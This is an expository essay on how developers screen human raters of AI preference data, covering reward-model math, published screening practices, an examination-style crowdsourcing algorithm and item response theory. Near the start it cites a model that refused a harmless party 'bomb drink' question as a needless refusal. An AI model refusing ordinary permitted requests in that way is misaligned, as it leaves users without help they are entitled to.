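# Screening human raters of AI preference data with moderately difficult test items

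## Preference labels and how raters are screened

Developers of chatbots and other AI systems train them partly on human judgments of quality. A person, called a rater, reads a prompt and two AI responses and marks the better one. The prompt and its two responses are a preference item, and the mark is a preference label. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train a reward model, a second model that can score any response, and then use the scores to train the AI itself. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

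Some raters know the subject and read closely, some read closely without knowing the subject, and some click through to finish sooner. A developer can recheck only a fraction of the labels, so it needs a way to tell good raters from bad ones. One design from crowdsourcing research scores workers, as in an exam, on items with known answers. It gives most of the weight to moderately difficult items, because nearly everyone passes the easy ones and even experts guess on the hardest. Whether this design can be used to identify good preference raters and weight their labels depends first on what happens to a label after the rater submits it.

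### From a click to a training signal

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, gives an example of a needless refusal. A user with a party later that day asked how to make "a bomb drink for everyone", and the model refused, calling a bomb drink illegal and potentially dangerous. Suppose a developer asks raters to choose between that refusal and a workable recipe for fruit punch. Any rater who has read the prompt will choose the recipe.

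The reward model assigns each response a number, r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, ties those numbers to the label:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. That chance rises to 73% if A leads by one point, 88% if it leads by two, and 95% if it leads by three. The difference between the scores is the log odds that a rater will prefer A, as Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. Because the probabilities depend only on this difference, adding ten points to every score doesn't change them.

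Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels more probable. The loss for each label is −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater chose. If response A, the punch, already leads by one point, the formula gives it a probability of 0.73. A label for A then widens the lead with a force (the slope of the loss) of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If a rater clicks B by mistake, the label narrows the lead with a force of 0.73. When the reward model already scores an item correctly by this margin, a wrong label therefore has almost three times the effect of a right one. A developer who trusts some raters more than others can multiply each label's loss by a rater weight, and a weight of zero excludes that rater's labels.

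Raters who answer at random weaken a measured preference but don't reverse it. If 90% of attentive raters would choose response A, but 30% of all labels come from people answering at random, the share for A falls to 78% and its fitted lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.3. A mistake that raters share, however, can reverse the order. If raters who skim tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to give longer responses higher scores.

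Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and split each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36 of them. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train the AI. The AI writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the AI drifts from the model it started as, because an AI trained too hard against a reward model begins to get high scores because of the reward model's errors. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the AI directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that almost all the questions about raters also apply to this method.

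There is some direct evidence that better labelling produces a better reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same raters labelled three similar sets of items under different conditions. The reward model improved on its starting version in all three. The gain was 1.1 points when raters also saw AI-generated notes on what each item called for, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and strong AI models as well. Before this labelling, reward models trained on the three sets had ended within 0.6 points of one another, so differences between the items probably do not explain the gap. Because the raters were the same throughout, the experiment supports giving raters better tools, and only indirectly supports choosing better raters.

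### Three points at which to check a rater

A developer can give applicants a qualification test before they begin work. The test consists of a set of items, an answer key that lists the responses counted as correct, and a pass mark. It stops bad labels before the developer pays for them, but applicants know they are being tested and may not try as hard afterward.

The second opportunity to screen raters comes during the work, when the developer can hide test items, called gold items, among the ordinary ones. Gold items can catch a rater who passed the entrance test and then lost interest, but each one costs money because the developer pays for a label it already has. Gold items so easy that only someone who wasn't reading could fail them are called attention checks, and the refusal paired with the punch recipe would make a good one. To make the item harder, the developer might replace the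 refusal with a second recipe that calls for ten times the right amount of rum, so that the rater has to read both recipes and know roughly how much rum goes into a bowl. If the second recipe is instead as good as the first but opens with a warning about driving home, careful and competent raters will disagree, because some will find the warning considerate and others will find it preachy. This item is contested rather than difficult, though both kinds produce disagreement.

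After the work is done, the developer can estimate each rater's reliability statistically, without an answer key, if each item has several labels. The simplest method gives higher estimates to raters who agree with the others more often. More elaborate models let the chance of a right answer depend on both the rater and the task. The weakness of this approach is that it treats the majority's answer as correct, so a lone expert among amateurs looks like a bad rater.

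Coyne points out that these checks rest on assumptions about the raters' role. If the developer writes the answer key, a rater who passes has shown that they can reproduce the developer's judgment, and their job is to apply that judgment to items the developer has no time for. Measuring agreement among raters also makes sense when they are all trying to establish a fact. Neither check suits a project that recruits raters to represent a population's varied preferences, because disagreement is part of what such a project is meant to record.

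### What developers have published

The two fullest accounts of rater screening from large developers are now dated. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers when ranking AI responses and flagging sensitive content. They also graded sample answers that the applicants wrote and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff for ranking and flagging, and made the final choice subjectively. They hired a second group from the same vendors without screening. The screened raters agreed with each other less often (72.6%) than the unscreened ones (77.3%). This does not show that the screening failed, because raters can agree and still be wrong, and the screening was aimed mainly at sensitivity to harmful content.

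Touvron and colleagues used four tests to screen raters for Llama 2. One covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. Another had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and required 80% agreement to pass. In a third, applicants graded and ranked answers in 31 questions. The answer key was the preferences of Meta's team, and applicants had to match it on more than 26 questions, or at least 87%. In the last test, they wrote their own responses.

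Some developers screened raters by agreement, but according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), Anthropic did not in its early work. It selected the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by any direct measure of label quality, hoping that a varied crowd would do better.

Since then the large developers have published very little. Chalkidis searched the public documentation for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for how each developer hires, selects and prepares raters, and last updated the survey in September 2025. Almost all the detail came from 2022 and 2023. There was nothing further for GPT-4 and its successors or for Llama 3 and 4, and nothing at all for Gemma and Qwen. Anthropic's later documents mention data-work platforms that engage and manage the workers, but give no test or pass mark. Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy: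 developers now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about human feedback, and AI-generated labels have replaced much of the human work. In some recent cases it is unclear whether human preference labels were used at all. Developers do still use human raters, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring specialists in 2025, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

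The usable descriptions of rater screening from 2025 and 2026 come with public datasets. The clearest example of a test for raters is in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which describes a reward model for image generators built from 1.17 million comparisons. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs of images. Each applicant then received 20 of those pairs at random and had to judge at least 16 correctly.

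That pass mark keeps out guessers, since a person who flips a coin on every pair would pass about six times in a thousand. It distinguishes much less clearly among people who are trying. An applicant who matches the key on 70% of such pairs in the long run will pass 24% of the time, compared with 63% for one who matches it on 80% and 96% for one who matches it on 90%. Ma and colleagues report an 80% "convergence rate" for the artists themselves. If that means a typical artist agreed with the keyed answer on four pairs in five, that artist would fail the test more than a third of the time.

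Wang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, relied more on credentials. The vendors Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed more than 6,400 raters for their dataset of about 40,000 items. Raters of science items needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of other languages needed fluency. Three to five people labelled each item on a scale from one response being much better to the other being much better. The team then kept the three labels closest to one another and threw out the item if even those three lay far apart. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wide split can mean either that an item is too subjective or that raters missed something, but their filter discards the item in both cases. Agreement in the final dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but this isn't independent evidence that the raters were good,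 because the team had already removed the outlying labels and the most disputed items.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of rater checks. It describes Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons in five languages, collected at Meta during 2025. Each task offered four responses instead of two. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. In one example, the prompt asks for a school science essay, but only one response is an essay. The other three are a joke, a recipe and some text on how to book a cruise. The team removed raters who failed two attention tests. Raters worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main collection only after it had passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors had rated at least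 85% of its written justifications as medium or high in quality. During the main collection, raters had to justify 28% of their choices, and the team removed people who repeatedly wrote poor justifications, pasted the same text or seemed to be using AI to write them.

Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters in all; 3,603 people took part in the dataset. The 350 covers every kind of check, so it is not a failure rate for the attention tests. Those tests made up 9.4% of tasks, so a rater saw just under one on average in the ten training tasks, and failing two must have been uncommon. The tests also could not distinguish a discerning rater from one who was only paying attention. Zhang and colleagues did not need an answer key for the ordinary items, because they told raters to follow only their personal opinion and wanted to capture the differences between people.

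As described, none of these tests selects items for moderate difficulty. Community Alignment's items are deliberately trivial, and Ma and colleagues drew theirs at random, so one applicant could easily get a harder test than another. The examination design would add the step of choosing items by difficulty.

### The argument for an examination

The case for using that design on preference raters rests on six premises.

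1. Preference items have correct answers, or at least enough of them do to fill a test.
2. Moderately difficult items separate strong raters from weak ones better than easy or very hard items do.
3. The score on those items measures the quality that the developer wants in a rater.
4. Hard items do no harm to experts. At worst an expert guesses on them, which adds noise to the score but does not systematically mark the expert below a weaker rater.
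5. A rater's score on the test predicts the quality of the labels that the same rater produces later, on ordinary items.
6. Using the score, whether to admit raters, exclude them or weight their labels, produces a better reward model than treating all raters alike.

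## The examination design and its results

The design comes from *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022), which addresses ordinary crowdsourcing, where several people label each tweet or web page without an answer key. An algorithm has to work out from the labels alone which answers are right and which workers are good.

Han and colleagues borrow the emphasis on moderately difficult items from school exams. But they have no answer key, so they have to estimate each item's difficulty and each worker's ability at the same time.

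### Workers, items and a formula

Han and colleagues describe four types of worker. Experts and normal workers do their best, sloppy workers answer carelessly, and a few spammers give wrong answers on purpose. The algorithm gives each worker a single number, the ability e, from 0 to 1, rather than assigning them to a type. In the simulations, an expert has an ability of about 0.85 and a spammer about 0.15. A sloppy worker's ability is about 1/k, where k is the number of options, and a normal worker's is halfway between 1/k and 1.

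They adapted these types from *Worker Types and Personality Traits in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2011), in which Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling studied 155 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who judged whether pages of digitized books were relevant to a topic. Kazai and colleagues sorted the workers by share of usable labels, speed and accuracy against trusted labels. They counted 42 diligent workers (slow and accurate), 25 competent (fast and accurate), 29 sloppy (fast and inaccurate), 22 incompetent (slow and inaccurate) and 37 spammers, who delivered few usable labels. Han and colleagues have no incompetent type. A rater who carefully reads two physics answers without knowing any physics would fit that type, but the single number e cannot distinguish that person from one who skims.

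Items have a difficulty d, also between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues give the name of the world's highest mountain as an easy question, and judging from a photograph whether a piece of porcelain is genuine as one that may defeat even experts. In their simulation 30% of items are easy (d around 0.15), 60% are medium and 10% are hard (d around 0.85). The chance that a worker gets an item right is

p = d/k + (1 − d) · e^d

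The first term represents random guessing, which is right one time in k and which workers rely on more as the item's difficulty d rises. The second term represents the worker's own ability, and it shrinks as d rises. Every worker answers correctly at d = 0 and guesses at d = 1.

With two options, an expert (e = 0.85) and a sloppy worker (e = 0.5) would have these chances of a correct answer:

| Difficulty d | Expert | Sloppy worker | Gap in points |
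|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 76.2% | 65.5% | 10.8 |
| 0.9 | 53.6% | 50.4% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap is widest at moderate difficulty, as in the exam analogy. Where it peaks depends on which two workers are compared: at about d = 0.45 for this pair, and just under 0.4 for an expert and a spammer. Han and colleagues chose 0.4 by comparing two workers whose abilities differ by 0.25, the average difference under their assumptions. The number of options does not affect this calculation, because both workers guess equally well and the guessing term cancels out.

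The formula is least realistic for easy items. With two options and d = 0.1, it gives a spammer with an ability of 0.15 a 79% chance of being right, although someone who deliberately answers incorrectly would miss nearly all such items. It also cannot represent a random clicker, since no value of e produces a 50% chance on every item. Under the formula, the easiest items therefore provide no information about a worker, whereas developers use attention checks because random clickers do fail them.

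An older method called GLAD, introduced by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), handles both cases. It sets the log odds of a correct answer equal to ability times easiness. A worker with zero ability therefore has a 50% chance of answering any two-option item correctly, and a worker with negative ability tends to pick the wrong answer, most reliably on the easiest items. On the hardest items every worker has a 50% chance, as in the formula of Han and colleagues.

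### Scoring workers without an answer key

When the algorithm scores a worker, it gives each item a weight that depends on the item's difficulty:

weight = d / 0.4 when d is below 0.4

weight = (1 − d) / 0.6 when d is 0.4 or more

The weight rises in a straight line from 0 at d = 0 to 1 at d = 0.4, then falls in a straight line to 0 at d = 1. A worker's ability is the weighted share of their answers that match the labels the algorithm has inferred. The whole procedure goes as follows:

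1. Collect at least three labels for each item, giving items to workers at random.
2. Take the majority's answer as the provisional label. Set each item's difficulty to the share of answers that differ from this label, and compute each worker's ability with the weights above.
3. Put the difficulties and abilities into the formula, and choose for each item the answer that best explains the labels it received.
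4. Recompute the difficulties and abilities from the new labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing. Then rank the workers and the items, and use any remaining budget to match them.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose three workers with ability 0.5 prefer response A and two with ability 0.9 prefer response B, on an item with difficulty 0.4. The formula gives each of the three a 65% chance of being right, or odds of 1.9 to 1, and each of the two a 78% chance, or odds of 3.4 to 1. Multiplying the odds within each group gives 6.8 for A and 11.9 for B, so the algorithm infers B with a probability of 64%. Since three of the five answers differ from the inferred label, the item's difficulty rises to 0.6.

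The scores are partly circular because the algorithm scores workers against labels that their own answers helped decide. If five workers all guess at random on two-option items, each will be in the majority 69% of the time. With the weights above, their first ability scores will average about 0.64.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates a vote in which workers gain weight each time they agree with the consensus, up to a cap. Expert and mediocre workers both ended with a median weight of 2.0. With three votes per item, even workers who tended to give wrong answers reached 1.9, so the weighted vote did no better than a plain majority. Han and colleagues' score is a share rather than a running total, so it would not climb to a cap this way, but it also depends on a consensus that the worker helped to form.

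### Why two options cause trouble

The weights are supposed to discount items on which everybody guesses, but with two options they hardly do. This is because the algorithm estimates difficulty as the share of answers that differ from the inferred label, and if that label is the majority's, the share cannot exceed 0.5. An item that splits workers 50/50 therefore has an estimated difficulty of 0.5 and a weight of 0.83. That is almost seven times the weight of an item that splits them 95/5, which has an estimated difficulty of 0.05 and a weight of 0.125.

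The method uses d, an item's difficulty, in two inconsistent ways. In the formula, d = 1 means that everybody guesses. But people who guess between two options are right half the time, so the algorithm records a difficulty of 0.5 for that item. With d = 0.5, the formula gives an expert a 71% chance of being right, even though the expert is only guessing. The mismatch is smaller with four options, where an even split gives a difficulty of 0.75 and a weight of 0.42, so the discount partly works.

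Preference items usually have few labels, which makes the effect easy to see. With five labels and a majority label, only three results are possible:

| Split of five labels | Estimated difficulty | Weight in a worker's score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3–2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Items with the closest possible split get the full weight, and unanimous items get none. A 3–2 split has a weight of 0.67 even if the algorithm overrules the majority.

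This can hide a real difference between two raters. Suppose each judges 20 items, of which 12 split the crowd 95/5 and eight split it 50/50 because everyone is guessing. A careful rater matches the inferred label on all 12 easier items and on four of the other eight. A careless rater matches it on nine of the 12 and four of the eight. Their plain accuracy scores are 80% and 65%, but their weighted scores are 59% and 55%, because the eight guessed items carry more than four-fifths of the total weight.

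Some of these evenly split items do deserve a high weight. Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers, nearly all of them weak, with two kinds of image. Everyone got the easy images right. On the hard ones, the weak labellers were right 54% of the time and the few good ones 95% of the time. (The paper prints the ratio as 25 good labellers to one bad, but its majority-vote error of 11.2% is only possible the other way round.) The hard images would split this crowd almost evenly, yet they are the only ones that distinguish good labellers from weak ones. GLAD, which estimates ability and difficulty together, cut the error to 4.5%. A near-even split can therefore mean that everyone is guessing, that a few experts know the answer or, on preference items, that the item is contested. The share of dissenting answers is the same in all three cases, so the weight is too.

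An answer key would not solve the problem, because people who guess between two options are still wrong about half the time. A developer could instead double the share of wrong answers before looking up the weight. The formula supports this correction, since with two options a worker of perfect ability makes errors at a rate of d/2. A 50/50 item would then have a weight of zero and an 80/20 item the full weight. But the correction would also discard the items that only a few experts can answer, which may be the ones a developer most needs for finding experts.

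### A simulation, two datasets and a quiz

Han and colleagues compared their algorithm with five others. Majority vote takes the most common answer and treats all workers alike. Weighted majority vote counts each worker in proportion to their estimated accuracy, and ZenCrowd does something similar with a probability model. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates a table for each worker that shows how often they give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. It can therefore detect a habit such as rating too many websites as pornographic. GLAD estimates the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each worker. None of the tests used preference data. The figures show how often each method inferred the right answer:

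| Method | Simulation, four options | 333 adult-content items, four options | 1,000 tweets, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52% | 75.97% | 69.6% |
| Weighted majority vote | 63% | 76.27% | 69.6% |
| ZenCrowd | 62% | 75.97% | 68.9% |
| Dawid–Skene | 64% | 76.57% | 69.5% |
| GLAD | 66% | 76.87% | 70.1% |
| Han and colleagues | 69% | 77.17% | 69.9% |

The only large difference is in the simulation, where the new algorithm beat majority vote by 17 points. Weighted majority vote, which ignores difficulty, gains 11 of those points, and the new algorithm's lead over GLAD is only three. (The paper prints GLAD's result as "66s", which must be a typo for 66%.) Han and colleagues built the simulated workers and items from their own four worker types and three difficulty levels, and they say their algorithm did best because its model was the closest to the simulation. The result shows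 that the procedure can recover answers when workers behave roughly as the formula assumes, but it cannot show that real workers behave that way.

On the adult-content data, the workers sorted websites into four ratings, from suitable for everyone to pornographic. Each of the 333 sites had about ten labels. The new algorithm got 257 right, GLAD 256 and majority vote 253. Even if the new algorithm and majority vote disagreed on only four sites, and the new algorithm was right on all four, this would be weak evidence, because a fair coin lands the same way four times in a row one time in eight.

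How this dataset is prepared affects accuracy far more than the choice of algorithm, so a lead of one website means very little. *SQUARE* (Sheshadri and Lease, 2013), which compared such methods, also used 333 of these websites, and its majority vote was right on 88.1% of them, compared with 76.0% for Han and colleagues. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 17 methods, reported only 36.0% for majority vote on a version of the data. Han and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with the survey's and suggest that the numerical differences come from which labelled samples each paper counted.

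The tweet labels are the closest of the three to preference labels. Workers marked each tweet as positive or negative, and each tweet had five labels on average. The new algorithm got 699 right, three more than majority vote and two fewer than GLAD. It took 46 minutes, while majority vote took less than a second. Although the weights should work poorly in this setting, they neither visibly harmed nor clearly improved the inferred answers.

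Han and colleagues suggest that the methods gave such similar results on both datasets because the workers were all qualified and steady. If workers are equally good, weighting them cannot help. But a majority vote that is right on only 70% of two-option items does not suggest a strong crowd. If five workers were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 84% of the time. For the majority to be right only 70% of the time, each worker would have to be right about 61% of the time. The other possibility is that many workers made the same mistakes, which would raise their scores under a method based on agreement.

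Han and colleagues omit two comparisons that would have tested the central idea. They do not test the same algorithm with every item weighted equally, which would show whether the peak at 0.4 adds anything. They also do not compare the estimated abilities with the true ones, although they set the true abilities themselves in the simulation. They report only how many items each method got right. A method can infer most answers correctly and still rank the workers badly, and a developer selecting raters mainly needs the ranking.

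Other studies have tested more broadly whether estimating difficulty helps, though not with these weights. Zheng and colleagues found that no method was best on all five of their datasets and that modelling difficulty brought no significant improvement. On a set of relevance judgments, GLAD was right 53.6% of the time, slightly less than majority vote at 54.2%, while Dawid–Skene reached 61.3%. Sheshadri and Lease found the same order when they averaged results over seven two-option datasets, with 78.7% for GLAD, 79.2% for majority vote and 82.2% for Dawid–Skene. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, applied item response theory, the statistical theory behind modern exams, to six crowdsourced datasets without an answer key. Their models also estimate difficulty, and they were more stable across datasets than most alternatives,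 though not always the most accurate.

Han and colleagues' last test was a quiz, the only test in which they chose the difficulty of real questions in advance. Ten of their classmates at a school of computer science each answered 20 questions with four options. The researchers expected the six questions on elementary mathematics to be easy, the twelve on computer science to be of medium difficulty and the two on geography to be hard. Almost everyone answered the mathematics and computer science questions correctly. On geography, the classmates gave 12 right answers out of 20, well above the five expected from guessing.

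The questions meant to be hard thus had an error rate of 0.4, the rate at which the weight is greatest, and those meant to be medium had a weight near zero. If Han and colleagues had scored their classmates with their own method, the result would have depended almost entirely on two geography questions. A developer who picks moderately difficult preference items by judgment could misjudge their difficulty in the same way, and would need to try the items on a group of raters first. Difficulty also depends on who takes the test, since other people might well have found the computer science questions hard.

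### A related method on preference data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene, an older method related to this approach, to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. The possible labels are that response A is better, that response B is better, or that the two are equal. For each possible true label, the method estimates how often a rater gives each of the three labels, so it can detect a rater who calls too many pairs equal. It assumes that every pair has a true preference, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary of the labels and not as a single objectively correct answer.

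They then weight each pair in the AI's training by how strongly the reliable raters agree. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.51 if five equally reliable raters split 3–2, and 0.88 if they are unanimous. Han and colleagues, who use weights to score workers rather than to train the AI, would give the 3–2 item full weight and the unanimous one none. A developer could use both sets of weights, and would then judge raters mainly on the items that count least in training.

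Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods that treat all pairs alike. They also say that their reliability scores account for difficulty, so a rater who happens to receive many ambiguous pairs is not penalized. That claim seems too strong, because Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater has the same error rates on every item, however difficult. A rater who receives mostly ambiguous pairs will match the inferred preference less often and will tend to score lower than an equally good rater who receives mostly easy pairs.

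## Which items separate raters when there are only two choices

The second premise, that moderately difficult items separate raters best, dates back to exam designers' work in the 1950s on which questions to ask. Their theory, item response theory, makes the premise precise. It describes a person's chance of answering an item correctly as a curve that rises with ability, and the curve's shape determines how much information a single answer provides. The calculation supports the premise, but when there are only two options, the best items are easier than "moderately difficult" suggests.

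### From ability to a right answer

The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts raters and items on the same scale. A rater with ability θ who faces an item with difficulty b has this chance of a right answer:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a rater and an item in place of the two responses, so the chance is again 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one point higher.

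The two-parameter model adds the item's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If an item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, a rater whose ability is one point above the item's difficulty is right 62% of the time. If a is 2, the same rater is right 88% of the time. Discrimination is separate from difficulty, so an easy item can distinguish sharply between two weak raters or hardly at all.

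In both models a weak enough rater is almost always wrong. But someone who clicks at random between two responses is right half the time, so the three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c. If S stands for the chance in the two-parameter formula, then

P = c + (1 − c) · S

With two options and c = 0.5, S is in effect the chance that the rater sees which response is better, and a rater who doesn't see it guesses between the two with equal probability. The floor is one half only if that assumption holds. When the worse response is longer or sounds more confident, weak raters may choose it more than half the time. Such an item has a lower floor and separates raters better than the calculations below suggest.

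### The most informative item

An answer provides information about ability if the chance of being right changes quickly with ability, compared with the random scatter in the answers. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information:

I = (slope of P)² / (P(1 − P))

The slope is the rate at which P rises with ability. Information sums across items, and the standard error of a rater's estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

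Without guessing, the slope is aP(1 − P), and the formula reduces to a²P(1 − P). This is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25a², so the best item for measuring a rater is one the rater gets right half the time.

With a guessing floor of one half, P = (1 + S)/2 and the slope is aS(1 − S)/2. The information becomes

I = a² · S²(1 − S) / (1 + S)

Setting the derivative to zero gives S² + S = 1, so S is 0.618 and P is 0.809. The best two-choice item is therefore one the rater gets right about 81% of the time. Its information is 0.09a², so a developer needs nearly three such items to learn as much as from one item that can't be guessed. If a = 1, reducing the standard error to half a point takes 45 of them, compared with 16 without guessing. Half a point is the difference between a rater who gets 81% of these items right and one who gets 86%.

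The best item is easier when raters can guess, because a right answer may be luck, while in this model a wrong answer always means that the rater failed to see the difference. A rater who gets 60% of items right saw the difference in only a third of the items they got right. At 81%, the proportion is about three-quarters.

| Chance that the rater is right | Information, as a share of the maximum |
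|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 81% | 100% |
| 85% | 96% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 97% | 30% |
| 99% | 11% |

Han and colleagues weight items most heavily when 40% of answers are wrong. A two-choice item that a rater misses 40% of the time provides less than a third of the maximum information about that rater, about the same as one the rater misses 3% of the time.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord (1951), in *An Investigation of the Relation of the Reliability of Multiple Choice Tests*, similarly concluded that whole tests are most reliable when the items are somewhat easier than halfway between the chance level and 100%. University guides for teachers give different figures. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* recommends two-choice items that 85% of students answer correctly, citing a 1952 article by Lord. The University of Texas at Austin's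 *Interpreting Test Results* recommends 75%, exactly halfway, although its text calls for slightly more. Both levels keep more than 90% of the maximum information, so the choice between them hardly matters.

Even careful raters make mistakes, and answer keys contain errors. *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model* (Magis, 2013) studies a model in which the probability of a correct answer can level off below 100%, even for the best raters. If those raters miss one item in 20, the same calculation shows that the most informative item is one that raters answer correctly 76% of the time, and its information falls by about a quarter, to 0.066a².

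A developer can recover some of the loss by offering more responses. With four options, as in Community Alignment, random guessing succeeds only 25% of the time. The most informative item is then one the rater gets right 68% of the time, and it gives 1.7 times as much information as the best two-choice item. This works only if all three worse responses would tempt a weak rater, and those in Community Alignment's attention tests would not.

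### Moderate for whom

The 81% describes one rater and one item, but a developer gives the same test to many raters. If the test has a single pass mark, it needs to be most accurate for raters close to that mark. For tests without guessing, *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty* (Lord, 1953) recommends items that people exactly at the pass mark get right half the time. Lord warns against the common misreading that a test for selecting the best 20% of applicants should use items that 20% of them answer correctly. With two options, such items would be very strange, because even people who guess are right half the time.

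Suppose that applicants' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that the items have a discrimination of 1.5. To admit the best fifth, a developer should choose items that an average applicant gets right 66% of the time, compared with 93% to exclude the worst fifth. Both sets are moderately difficult for people near the relevant pass mark, who get 81% of the items right. The sets aren't interchangeable, because an item chosen to find the best fifth provides only 12% of its maximum information for an applicant on the border of the worst fifth.

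An item's discrimination matters more than whether its difficulty is ideal. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so one item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1. Difficulty is easier to get roughly right. A pilot with fifty raters near the pass mark would estimate an item's success rate to within about 11 percentage points, and any rate from 70% to 92% gives at least two-thirds of the maximum information.

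The University of Washington guide measures an item's discrimination by correlating results on that item with scores on the rest of the test. It classes a correlation above 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor. A negative correlation may mean the answer key is wrong, because the people who did best elsewhere are choosing the other answer. The guide warns that a high correlation shows only that an item is consistent with the rest of the test. If every item rewards a preference for long responses, the items will correlate well with each other and the test will select raters who like long responses.

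### Three meanings of difficulty

In these models, each item has a correct answer, and more able raters are more likely to find it. The punch recipe with too much rum fits that description, but the contested one with the warning about driving home does not. If two recipes differ only in the number of orange slices, raters have almost no basis for choosing between them.

Missed flaws, differences in standards and small gaps in quality can all produce the same 60/40 split. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that the two responses in a pair often differ only subtly, and that some raters value detailed explanations or strict refusals more than others do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels may reflect no underlying preference.

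Asking the same rater twice helps identify small gaps between responses, because a rater with a firm standard should give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who prefers one response 80% of the time would agree with their earlier choice at that same rate of 68%, if the two choices were independent. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were less consistent than those marked "much better", and the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to test their models.

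Other ways to measure the gap are less direct. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares stated strength, agreement between raters and response time as signals of preference strength. Relying on agreement makes a contested item look close, even if every rater has a strong opinion. Response time avoids that problem but was only weakly related to strength, with a median correlation of −0.08 within each rater's own labels.

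Small gaps also require a different curve. Researchers who train reward models usually assume that raters are noisily rational, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains. A rater with rationality β, comparing two responses whose quality differs by g, then has this chance of choosing the better one:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg))

GLAD has the same form as the noisily rational model, with ability in place of β and easiness in place of g. In the three-parameter model, a rater with enough ability gets any item right, so very hard items can help to find experts. In the noisily rational model, every rater guesses when the gap g is close to zero, whatever their ability. The exam analogy's claim that even experts guess on the hardest items therefore fits items with small gaps better than items with hidden flaws.

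The best item is also different under this model, because the information about β, g²P(1 − P), is largest when the rater is right about 92% of the time. A developer who doesn't know which model fits can choose items that raters near the pass mark get right about 87% of the time. Such items provide more than 90% of the maximum information under either model. Neither model applies to a contested item, where ability does not determine which response a rater chooses.

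### Evidence from real workers

The largest direct comparison of good and poor workers at different levels of difficulty comes from Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*. They analysed 250,000 answers that 3,000 workers gave to 2,700 multiple-choice items on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. Each item had at least 50 answers, and the researchers counted the majority's answer as correct. They divided both the workers and the items into nine equal groups by error rate. The figures show how many percentage points higher each group's error rate was than that of the best ninth of workers:

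| Items | Second-best ninth of workers | Middle ninth | Worst ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest ninth | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Third-easiest ninth | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Middle ninth | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Third-hardest ninth | 7 | 18 | 47 |
| Hardest ninth | 19 | 29 | 50 |

Nearly all workers performed alike on the easiest items, which supports half of the premise. The gap between workers kept growing through the hardest ninth of items, so the data don't support the other half, that the hardest items stop separating workers.

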